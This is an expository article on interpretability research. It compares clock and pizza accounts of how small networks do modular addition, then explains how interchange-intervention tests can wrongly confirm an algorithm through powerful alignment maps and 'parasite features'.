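q = (average spread among inputs with the same a − b) / (spread among all inputs),

where "spread" means the standard deviation of the correct logit. In the ideal pizza, all inputs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so q is 0. Zhong and colleagues regard values from 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and values from 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks.

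For an ideal clock, q is undefined because the correct logit is the same on every input, which makes both spreads zero. Model B's q of 0.85 therefore measures variation that the clock formula doesn't predict. That variation has little to do with distance, which is evidence against a pizza but only indirect evidence for a clock.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how closely a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings align. Each gradient lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate of that embedding. Zhong and colleagues took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and averaged it over 100 random combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer.

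Since the pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, a small change has the same effect whichever embedding receives it, and the ideal score is 100%. For the clock, the gradients of the logit with respect to the two embeddings point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), where c is the candidate answer. Their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all input pairs. Model B is neither a pure pizza nor a pure clock, since its score of 33.36% is well below 100% and too far from zero to be explained by sampling only 100 combinations.

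*Circle isolation* is a much larger intervention. It removes all but one or a few circles from the embeddings. With one circle, Model A's accuracy falls to zero at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts for numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b. Elsewhere the paper reports 99.7% accuracy for Model A with its three main circles. This is higher than the 91.4% in the table but below Model B's 100%.

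After isolation, Model B's correct logit varied with a + b, which Zhong and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but makes small errors when it turns the result into logits.

For the last measurement, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles and compared all 205,379 logits with the two ideal formulas. The pizza formula explained between 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance, and this almost perfect fit is the evidence for it. The clock formula explained between 75.38% and 75.62%. Because the formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c), the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in an ideal pizza, so its score doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters clock.

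When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network uses the pizza algorithm and gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock. The two measures mostly agreed in their experiments, since networks with low distance irrelevance nearly always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1.

### Varying the strength of attention

To find out what makes a network learn one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between Model A and Model B. They replaced the attention pattern M, which controls how much information each token receives from the others, with

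M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a constant pattern of ones. The *attention rate* α is 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B. They chose α at random between 0 and 1 for each run and, in a second set of runs, also varied the network's width, the length of its embeddings, between 32 and 512. They kept only networks that answered every held-out input correctly.

One-layer networks with circular embeddings implemented the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is a single number at any width.

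A network with full attention (an attention rate of 1) doesn't always learn a clock. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found one of width 1,024 with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by their measures. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with full attention, but it gradually disappeared. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids in which certain circles work like clocks and others like pizzas.

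Most networks in these experiments were labeled neither clock nor pizza, because their embeddings were not circular by the paper's criterion. The share with circular embeddings was 34.31% among successful one-layer networks, and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for networks with two, three and four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

The way a network combines its embeddings also matters when there is no attention. Zhong and colleagues trained simple networks that either added the two embeddings or concatenated them before a single hidden layer. The networks that concatenated them were more likely to have non-circular embeddings, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. After circle isolation, their logits were similar to a clock's but not identical. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

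### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one strategy. They name it after the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on in steps of 7, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on in steps of 13. Only 10 is on both lists. Every number from 0 to 90 can be recovered this way because 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 are different primes.

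The theorem can't split a sum modulo 59 this way because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version, in which sets of near neighbors on a circle replace the exact lists. One group of neurons in Model A has frequency 15. On its circle, going from a to a + 4 takes 15 × 4 = 60 steps, one more than the 59 in a full turn, so numbers that differ by 4 are neighbors. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number also does so to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbors an *approximate coset*.

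Each frequency gives higher logits to a different set of candidates around the correct answer, so adding the logits from several circles narrows down the candidates, much as comparing the two lists does.

The account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, m of them give the correct answer a lead of more than δm over every other answer with probability at least ρ when

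m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 1/2, this reduces to about m > ln p. For p = 59, ln p is 4.08, so five frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.78. The proof uses approximations, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The main prediction is that the number of frequencies grows with ln p, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that clock and pizza networks follow almost the same logarithmic curve.

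The most direct evidence comes from replacing neurons. McCracken and colleagues approximated the input to each first-layer neuron, before ReLU, by the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

The numbers φ and ψ are *phases*, which shift the two waves. The researchers replaced the neurons' real values with the fitted waves and checked whether the network still answered every input correctly. They did this for ten learning rates and a range of penalties on large weights, with ten training runs for each combination. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept perfect accuracy, and a large share passed. In transformers with several layers, fitting the neurons in later layers also required waves in a + b.

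This is an intervention test, and it supports the description of the neurons. It doesn't rule out that the networks use different circuits, and McCracken and colleagues don't claim that it does. They define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, and write that clock and pizza circuits can compute its features in very different ways. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the program stores its data in a queue or a linked list.

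McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the non-circular embeddings. A plot of two embedding directions shows a circle when both have the same frequency and a looping curve when the frequencies differ. They demonstrate this on a network trained with modulus 91 and say it answers the open questions about such embeddings.

This explains the shape of the curves but probably not the low share of circular networks. Zhong and colleagues scored each direction separately by how closely it matched a single wave. A pure wave gets a perfect score whichever direction it is plotted against, so mismatched pairs alone can't lower the score. A network would fail the criterion if its main embedding directions each mixed several frequencies, or if they weren't waves at all.

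### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a stronger claim in a December 2025 paper that also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They say that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, and that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

Their argument starts from the wave formula for first-layer neurons. Suppose that a neuron's two phases are equal, so ψ = φ. The addition formula for cosines then gives

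N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

The phase φ varies between neurons, but the two sums in brackets are the same for all of them. These sums are the coordinates of the embedding sum E_a + E_b, which is twice the average used in the pizza algorithm. A group of 100 neurons with the same frequency therefore carries only two independent numbers, and if we plot these for all input pairs, the points fill a disc.

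If the two phases vary independently, the group carries four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which keep the two inputs separate. The points then lie on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock predicts a third shape, a circle, because attention would already have added the angles and the neurons would receive only cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b).

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested these predictions on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, including Model A and Model B, so both papers used the same network as their example of a clock. They took one group of neurons from each model, with frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B, and looked for the directions in which the neurons' values varied most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. A network that joined the embeddings end to end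 needed four directions, each with about 25% of the variation, as expected for a torus.

The disc in Model B is strong evidence against the simple picture in which attention adds the angles and passes the result to the next layer, but it comes from one frequency group in one network. The theorem behind the general claim that clocks don't occur in practice assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. This assumption already excludes the clock, because such a sum contains no products of a's coordinates with b's. The general claim therefore depends on how well the wave formula fits trained networks.

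It fits well but not perfectly. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons that also contain a wave in a + b, which does require products. They conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linearity, too weak for all the neurons of one frequency to compute the sum of the angles in the first layer. On this account, Model B's architecture includes the clock's distinctive operation, but that operation contributes only a small part of the computation.

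The researchers also followed the shapes through deeper networks, using 100 training runs for each type with one, two or three layers. They counted the holes in each cloud of points, since a disc has none and a circle has one. With constant or ordinary attention, the first layer usually had a disc, and later layers had either a disc or a circle. The logits sometimes appeared to form a disc too, but in the cases the researchers checked by hand, their method had missed a small hole.

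### What the larger samples show

The two released networks are too few to support a claim about trained networks in general, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types. Two types were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other joined them end to end.

For every neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair that produced its strongest response. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b, so a network that uses the disc should have its strongest responses on or near the a = b diagonal. The strongest responses were concentrated there in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that added embeddings, but were spread widely in the networks that concatenated them.

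Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the types using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. They also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures for every network, using all combinations of inputs and candidate answers instead of a sample of 100. The table is best read across each row.

| Property compared | Constant vs ordinary attention | Constant attention vs adding embeddings | Ordinary attention vs joining embeddings |
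|---|---|---|---|
| Position of strongest response | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.172 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 0.753 | 1.099 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.273 | 1.236 |

The first row supports the claim that the two kinds of transformer are very similar. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034, which matters little here.) The small difference between them is statistically significant, so they aren't identical, but with thousands of sampled neurons, a test can detect differences too small to matter. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than its significance.

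The last row is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the transformers are very close to each other under all metrics, but in their own table they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". They correctly point out that the ranges overlap and that neither of the older measures always identifies the type of attention. The measures are therefore imperfect classifiers, but the two groups can still behave differently, and their gradient symmetricity clearly differs on average.

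According to the appendix, these measures also show that both kinds of transformer are far from simply adding the embeddings, but the main text describes both as nearly the same as the networks that do add them. Both statements can be true if the first-layer values resemble a sum while the network as a whole responds differently to changes in its embeddings.

Differences in training make the comparison with the original experiments less direct. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the input pairs, all at once, with a strong penalty on large weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% in batches of 59, with much weaker penalties that were 25 times as large for ordinary attention as for constant attention. Their 703 networks per type are good evidence about that set-up, but they don't show what share of the original networks would have had a disc.

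### Facts, levels and geometry

Part of the dispute is factual. Zhong and colleagues reported that Model B's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b when only one circle remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons of a frequency group in Model B respond most strongly when a and b are close, and argue that the logits must therefore depend on a − b too. Both findings could be correct. The argument about the logits relies on the neurons' summed activity, which the network never computes, and the output weights could cancel much of the dependence. In a transformer, part of the signal also reaches the output without passing through these neurons.

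It would help to compare Model B's logits with the clock and pizza formulas, circle by circle, as Zhong and colleagues did for Model A. If the pizza formula fitted better than the clock formula in Model B too, the case for a separate clock algorithm would be much weaker. Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

Whether the networks run the same algorithm also depends on what counts as one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four types of network approximate the same map, from a torus that represents the two inputs to a circle that represents the answer. They accept that the networks may reach the circle through different intermediate shapes, including the disc. But this map is modular addition itself, so any network that places its inputs on circles and answers correctly computes it in some form. The programs P1 and P2 also compute the same function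 through different intermediate sums. If an algorithm includes its intermediate variables, two networks can share a map and still run different algorithms.

The approximate Chinese remainder account is more specific, since it describes sets of neighbors at several frequencies, but it is still compatible with both circuits. The ideal clock and the ideal pizza both give high logits to the neighbors of the correct answer on every circle and combine the circles by addition. Networks could therefore share the strategy McCracken and colleagues describe while carrying it out in the two ways Zhong and colleagues describe.

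The remaining disagreement is about whether shared geometry shows a shared algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, infer that clock and pizza circuits are equivalent representations because their shapes are equivalent. However, the shape records only the values that ordinary inputs produce. Consider an illustrative layer that combines the two embeddings as

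(|E_b|² · E_a + |E_a|² · E_b) / 2,

where |E_a| is the length of a's embedding. All embeddings have length 1, so on every input this equals the pizza's average, and the disc is exactly the same. But if we triple the embedding of 10 on the input (10, 20), the first term is multiplied by 3 and the second by 9. The combined vector now leans toward 20, and the answer becomes 35, where the ordinary pizza gives 25. Two layers can have identical geometry on all 3,481 inputs and still combine their embeddings by different rules.

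Attention could produce a difference of this kind, because its weights also depend on the embeddings. That would explain how Model B can have a pizza-like disc and a gradient symmetricity of only 33%. Stretching one embedding in Model B would test this more directly than either measurement. The answer should stay the same if the network adds angles and change if it averages points. The result would need careful interpretation, because trained neurons have constant terms that don't stretch with the embedding, and stretching by a large factor could disrupt either kind of network.

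## How a wrong algorithm can pass an intervention test

A single unused neuron can make an intervention test accept the wrong algorithm. The network N1 has the hidden state (a + b, c) and runs P1. Under any alignment map, it matches P2 on at most 13.3% of swaps. Now add a third neuron that stores b and has an outgoing weight of zero. The new network, N4, which is again an illustration and not a published experiment, has the hidden state

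(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (a + b, c, b)

and still answers with h₁ + h₂. (Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are single numbers, not layers.) The following alignment map is linear and invertible:

t = h₂ + h₃, u = h₁ − h₃, w = h₃.

On every ordinary input, t equals b + c and u equals a, the two values that P2 adds. The third coordinate, w, is left over. The table shows what happens when t from the source (4, 5, 9) replaces t in a run on (1, 2, 3).

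| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | t | u | w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 9) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Base with the source's t | 3 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

P2 also returns 1 + 14 = 15. The match holds for all million pairs of inputs, because h₁ + h₂ = (u + w) + (t − w) = u + t, which is P2's last step. N4 therefore has an IIA of 100% for P2, and it still passes every swap for P1.

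Deleting the idle neuron turns N4 back into N1, for which P2 fails badly, without changing any of N4's answers. The neuron matters only during the swap. To raise t from 5 to 14, the map adds 9 to h₂. Six of the nine come from the difference in c and three from the difference in b, which the map reads from the idle neuron. In an ordinary run, nothing carries the idle neuron's value to h₂, so the intervention creates the connection that P2 needs. The idle neuron has the same role as the auxiliary variable that made a refinement mapping from P2 to P1 possible.

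The swap also sets h₂ to 12, although c, a digit, is at most 9. Over all pairs, 33% of swaps set h₂ below 0 or above 9. The other 67% produce a state that some ordinary input also produces.

No rotation of N4's hidden state passes every swap for P2. A rotation has to write along the same directions it reads, so if it reads b from the idle neuron, it also writes part of the change there, where it has no effect. More precisely, a swap under a rotation changes the total h₁ + h₂ by

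g · (source state − base state),

where g is the projection of the output weights (1, 1, 0) onto the swapped directions. P2 requires the total to change by the difference in c plus the difference in b, so g would have to be (0, 1, 1). That vector is as long as (1, 1, 0), and a projection preserves a vector's length only if it leaves the vector unchanged. Since the two vectors differ, no such rotation exists. N4 rounds its total to the nearest whole number, but the mismatch is too large for rounding to hide.

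### Any network, any algorithm

N4's map is simple. If the map can take any invertible form, much more becomes possible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some alignment map then makes a network pass every interchange intervention for any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle list them one by one. This holds for text, since every text is a finite string of symbols.
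2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network already gives the correct answer to every input.

N1 fails the second assumption because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden state. This is why no alignment map of any form could make P2 pass the test. With the idle neuron, the hidden state contains a + b, c and b, which together determine the whole input, so the assumption holds.

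An algorithm with one intermediate variable v and a network with one hidden layer illustrate the idea of the proof. The map stores the value of v in one coordinate and the complete input in the others, so an ordinary run on x has the coordinates (v(x), x). Because different inputs have different hidden states, the map can match each pair (v(x), x) to the network's actual hidden state on x, and the answer is correct by the fifth assumption.

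A swap from x′ produces the combination (v(x′), x). If v has different values on the two inputs, no ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can pair it with any unused hidden state, including one that the rest of the network turns into the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore works much like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

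For deeper networks, the proof goes through the layers in order. At each layer, the assigned coordinates must give the right values of the algorithm's variables, and the rest of the network must still produce the algorithm's answer after every earlier swap. The spare neurons preserve the information about earlier variables that later layers need. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the resulting map as a form of extreme overfitting, because it depends on perfect knowledge of both the hidden states and the network.

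The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized transformer with unlimited numerical precision almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states. The third assumption can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, though in practice such models seem able to produce every token. For modular addition with an odd modulus, the theorem implies that any accurate network that meets the assumptions would pass the intervention test for both the clock and pizza algorithms.

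The resulting problem is called the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. If they allow every map, a perfect score carries no information about the network's algorithm.

### High scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search will find it. To test how easily a search succeeds, Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The first swaps whole neurons, the second uses the orthogonal matrices of distributed alignment search, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can transform the hidden state in complicated, nonlinear ways but has an exact inverse.

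Their main task was *hierarchical equality*, the task behind the earlier examples with pairs of shapes. The network receives four objects, each a list of four numbers, and decides whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The researchers trained small networks with three layers until they were more than 99% accurate, then tested three candidate algorithms:

- One compares each pair separately, then compares the two results.
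- One compares only the left pair as a separate step and does the rest in a single step.
- One merely copies the first object, x₁, and then computes the answer in a single step.

The apparent location of a variable can depend on the kind of map used. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. A researcher might take this as evidence that the network makes these comparisons early and no longer holds them as separate variables later. With the reversible networks, however, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers.

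IIA for the algorithm that copies x₁ stayed near 50% with every map, even though a perfect map can exist by the theorem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since x₁ still seemed to be present in the hidden states. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the difficulty of finding such maps as a reason to doubt that the maps give good causal explanations. But in randomly initialized networks, where the search should have failed because they had learned nothing, the most powerful maps reached an IIA above 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs.

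The results on language models were more extreme. In *indirect object identification*, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. The researchers tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters ever learned the task.

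Randomly initialized models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they can't do the task. Exact abstraction includes input-output agreement, which these models lack, so the scores must come from pairs of different inputs. On such pairs, swapping through the map can steer the model to the predicted answer.

The researchers also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a reversible network with eight layers aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Scores for linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

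Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps follow what the model has learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may contribute part of the solution too.

### Parasite features

N4 shows that a linear map can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, investigate how this happens in trained language models. They consider two kinds of direction in the space of hidden states:

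- Along a *discriminating direction*, inputs fall into two separate groups, such as sentences with masculine and feminine subjects.
- Along a *steering direction*, moving the hidden state far enough changes the output in a predictable way, for example from "is" to "are".

A *parasite feature* combines a discriminating direction with an unrelated steering direction. The alignment map reads the difference between the source and the base along one and writes it along the other. When a linear map swaps a single coordinate, the new hidden state is

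base + [r · (source − base)] d,

where r is the direction the map reads and d is the direction it writes. In N4, r is (0, 1, 1) and d is (0, 1, 0), so the map reads the idle neuron without writing to it.

Suppose masculine subjects lie at −1 and feminine subjects at +1 along the discriminating direction, and all the sentences lie at −3 along the steering direction. The model writes a singular verb when the state is below −1 along the steering direction and a plural verb when it is above +1. If the map multiplies each difference by 5, swapping a feminine value into a masculine sentence moves the state by 2 × 5 = 10, from −3 to 7, and the verb becomes plural. Two masculine subjects might differ by 0.1, and swapping their values moves the state by only 0.5, which leaves the verb singular.

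Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist and the groups are separated well enough. The separation is enough if a single multiplier is large enough that every swap between groups changes the output and small enough that no swap within a group does. The directions may be perpendicular and may concern unrelated concepts. The proof also relies on the network's ordinary answers matching the algorithm's, although the theorem doesn't list this condition.

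A second theorem covers rotations, which cannot read along one direction and write along another. It requires a larger separation between the groups, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference. In N4, restricting the map to rotations excludes P2 only when the idle neuron's values are small. If that neuron stored 5b instead of b, a rotation that reads and writes along the direction (0, 0.979, 0.204) would pass every swap of t for P2. On the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the swap would give a total of 14.75, which the network would round to 15. Over all pairs, the total would never be off by more than 0.4, so it would always round to the correct integer.

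To test for parasite features in a real model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the man next to the counter" the verb should be "is", and after "the woman next to the counter" it should be "are". They searched for this rule in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the whole hidden state, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates and swapped one of them.

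The search found a coordinate that gave gender strong control over the verb when swapped. The more flexible map also outperformed rotations in Qwen2-1.5b, another language model. At the best layer, its swap made the target verb about 17 times as likely relative to the original one, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT2-medium, however, both maps gave a factor of about 12 or 13 at the best layer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that rotations may also find parasite features in that model.

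An exact test would still reject the gender rule, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" and a swap from the same sentence cannot change that. In training, the researchers required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the verb's odds unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that a swap can create an artificial connection, but it is not an example of an algorithm passing the whole test.

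Their second task is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible and the model gives the right answers. According to a benchmark for interpretability methods, language models may use a carry variable to add two-digit numbers. If so, swapping the carry value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into a run on 27 + 64 = 91 should change the answer to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A search with the slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the answer.

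Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use it.

The researchers moved the hidden states of test problems to points across the plane that the map had found. Problems with a carry lay apart from those without one along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. When they repeated this for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

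Removing the plane from the hidden state lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the model needed this information to carry, accuracy should have dropped much further. But language models sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need it.

Finally, the researchers trained maps that used the carry to change the answer by some number other than 10. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way.

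The model may still store a carry variable in another form. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge they use informally. The term is easy to apply to gender and verb number, which English keeps separate, but harder to apply to two quantities in the same addition.

### Subspace illusions and divergent representations

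Researchers had already debated a similar problem. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps can produce *interpretability illusions*. In their account, one direction separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a second is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when activated. Swapping along a direction between the two makes the network appear to use the information in the first.

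Makelov and colleagues objected to such swaps because they use the network's *null space*, the directions in which a change doesn't affect the output. In a reply the same year, Wu and colleagues argued that using the null space doesn't by itself make a swap misleading, because a genuine variable can lie partly inside it.

A small change to N4 supports the reply. If the idle neuron stores a copy of s = a + b instead of b, the hidden state is (s, c, s). Both copies change when s changes, and half of the direction in which they change lies in the null space. A rotation that swaps both copies together moves the network to a state that an ordinary input could produce, and the answer changes exactly as P1 predicts. This swap uses a connection that the network already has, whereas the swap that let P2 pass the test creates a new one.

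These illusions are a special case of parasite features. In a parasite feature, the discriminating direction may carry information that the network uses for another purpose, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so a check for null spaces or inactive directions would miss some parasite features.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also discuss *divergent representations*, Grant and colleagues' 2025 term for hidden states that become active in directions the network doesn't normally use. For example, the swap that set N4's h₂ to 12 produced a value outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which stays in the null space, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

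Whether the unusual value matters depends on the rest of the network. Suppose N4's last layer treats any h₂ below 0 as 0 and any above 9 as 9. The network's ordinary answers stay the same, and so do the results of all swaps for P1, because those swaps only put digits into h₂. But the swap for P2 now gives 3 + 9 = 12 instead of 15, and P2's score falls from 100% to 67%. The remaining matches come from swaps that produce ordinary states, so a check for unusual values would not flag them.

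### Remedies and their limits

Each of the usual remedies addresses a different way in which a wrong algorithm can pass.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations or other simple maps | A powerful map can fit any algorithm | Parasite features with a large enough separation |
| Test the map on new kinds of input | A map can memorize its training examples | Parasite features that follow a general rule |
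| Remove the supposed variable | The network may not use the information | A false variable that borrows a direction the network uses for something else |
| Repeat the search on a random network | The map may supply the algorithm itself | Features that exploit what a network has learned |

A restricted map may miss a variable that the network stores in a form the restriction excludes. Researchers who trained probes had a similar debate about how complex a probe should be. They proposed several measures, such as penalizing complicated probes or checking how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. Sutter, Minder and colleagues report that this debate was never settled, and they recommend deciding case by case. A researcher with good reason to expect a linear representation can use linear maps, while others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

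Testing on new inputs is an effective way to detect memorization. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its IIA was low. Its earlier near-perfect scores had depended on the same names appearing in training and testing. The alignments in the Alpaca study passed tests of this kind.

But testing on new inputs doesn't reveal every false variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map that let a review's topic determine its sentiment, with entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, swapping the topic still made the target sentiment about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The linear map for N4 generalizes even better, because it works for numbers of any size.

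A removal test can mislead if it removes too much. In N4, setting the idle neuron to zero leaves every answer unchanged, which shows that the network doesn't need t. Removing both numbers that the map uses to compute t would also delete c and make most answers wrong, which could look like evidence that the network needs t. The Llama result is more informative because the model lost so little performance when the researchers removed both directions together. A similar test is impossible for the gender rule because the model doesn't follow that rule.

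Testing the map on a random network gives a baseline, as in the Alpaca study. On indirect object identification, a perfect score with a reversible network as the map is not evidence that a model implements the algorithm, because random models score just as high.

But this control may miss parasite features, because a random network may have none of the many directions that steer verbs or sums in a trained one. A better control for them is to keep the trained network and test an absurd algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this with an algorithm in which a carry changes the answer by 7. If both the absurd algorithm and the plausible one pass, the test was too easy.

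### The older triviality argument

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before researchers looked for algorithms in neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace it to attempts to say when a physical system, such as a brain, implements a computation. They attribute an early answer to Hilary Putnam, that a system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that its physical changes follow the computation's steps. Putnam and John Searle later argued that this condition is trivial because it lets almost anything count as a computer.

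For example, suppose a stone warming in the sun passes through three temperatures. If we label the first "the input is (1, 2, 3)", the second "s = 3" and the third "the answer is 6", then the stone has run P1 under this mapping.

David Chalmers replied that an implementation also has to match the computation's causal structure. Each part of the computation's state needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and these counterparts must affect one another as the computation requires. The mapping must therefore also hold in circumstances that didn't occur. The stone fails because no part of it corresponds to c, so there is nothing one could alter to change the "answer" from 6 to 12.

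Interchange interventions test exactly this kind of claim, but Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that they don't rule out triviality, and read the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. Under an unrestricted map, a network has separate parts and responds correctly to every swap, yet it can pass as an implementation of almost any algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on hierarchical equality. A circuit computes d₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and d₂, which is already the final answer. It never compares the second pair separately, but d₁ and d₂ determine the result of that comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when d₁ = d₂. For instance, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "false", the second pair must differ. The circuit can therefore be re-described as comparing each pair and then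 comparing the results. This description correctly predicts the effects of interventions, as long as an intervention on the first comparison may change both d₁ and d₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't consider this a complete failure. A researcher can use the re-description to control the system in terms of meaningful variables and to change one variable without disturbing the others. On a common philosophical view, a causal explanation has to provide this sort of control. If the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behavior, they are inclined to accept that the circuit implements both algorithms.

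They argue for constraining maps because prediction requires new inputs to set the right variables to the right values. This is more likely if the variables correspond to something in how the system works than if they exist only in a complicated re-description of it. Linear maps are attractive for this reason, although the best restriction may differ between artificial networks and brains.

It is unclear how much this restriction limits the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. However, they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see growing evidence that language models also represent some concepts non-linearly.

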